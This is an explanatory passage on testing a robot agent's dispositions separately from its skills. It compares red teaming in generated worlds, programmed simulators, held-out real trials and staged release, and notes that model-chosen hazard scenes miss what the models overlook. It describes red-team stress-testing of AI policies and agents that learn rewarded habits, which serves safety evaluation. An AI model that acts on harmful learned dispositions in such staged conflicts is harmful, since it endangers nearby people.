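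Testing a disposition requires cases where different dispositions would lead to different behavior, the same kind of case that helps in training. For example, the tester can move the spoons out of the left-hand drawer and record where the robot goes, whether or not it ends up with a spoon. The tester also has to check separately that the robot has the necessary skill. If the robot removes the scissors when told to but leaves them in place when told to close the laptop, leaving them reflects its dispositions. If it can't pick up scissors at all, leaving them is much weaker evidence about its dispositions.

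Of the methods above, red teaming in a separate generated world tests dispositions most directly, because a tester can stage many such conflicts without endangering anyone. It also requires less accuracy from the simulator than training does. To judge the red-block attempt, a tester needs to see the gripper reach the hand, but the model doesn't need to show the injury correctly. A programmed simulator or a real kitchen is a better place to test the spoon habit, because a generated drawer has no fixed contents.

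Held-out real trials can also test an agent's dispositions if they include staged conflicts, and they are needed to confirm findings from generated trials. A programmed simulator can test dispositions too, but only for harms that a program can detect, such as contact with a glass. Staged release can reveal tendencies that nobody thought to test, but only if the right situation arises and someone notices. The training world is the worst place to test dispositions, because any habit the agent learned there was rewarded there.

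Red teaming can find only the conflicts that a person or model thinks to stage. Choromanski and colleagues used one Gemini model to choose hazardous scenes for policies from the Gemini Robotics family. If the model and the policies both overlook a hazard, such as a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove, the tests will not include it. People who work in kitchens could suggest some of the missing scenes.
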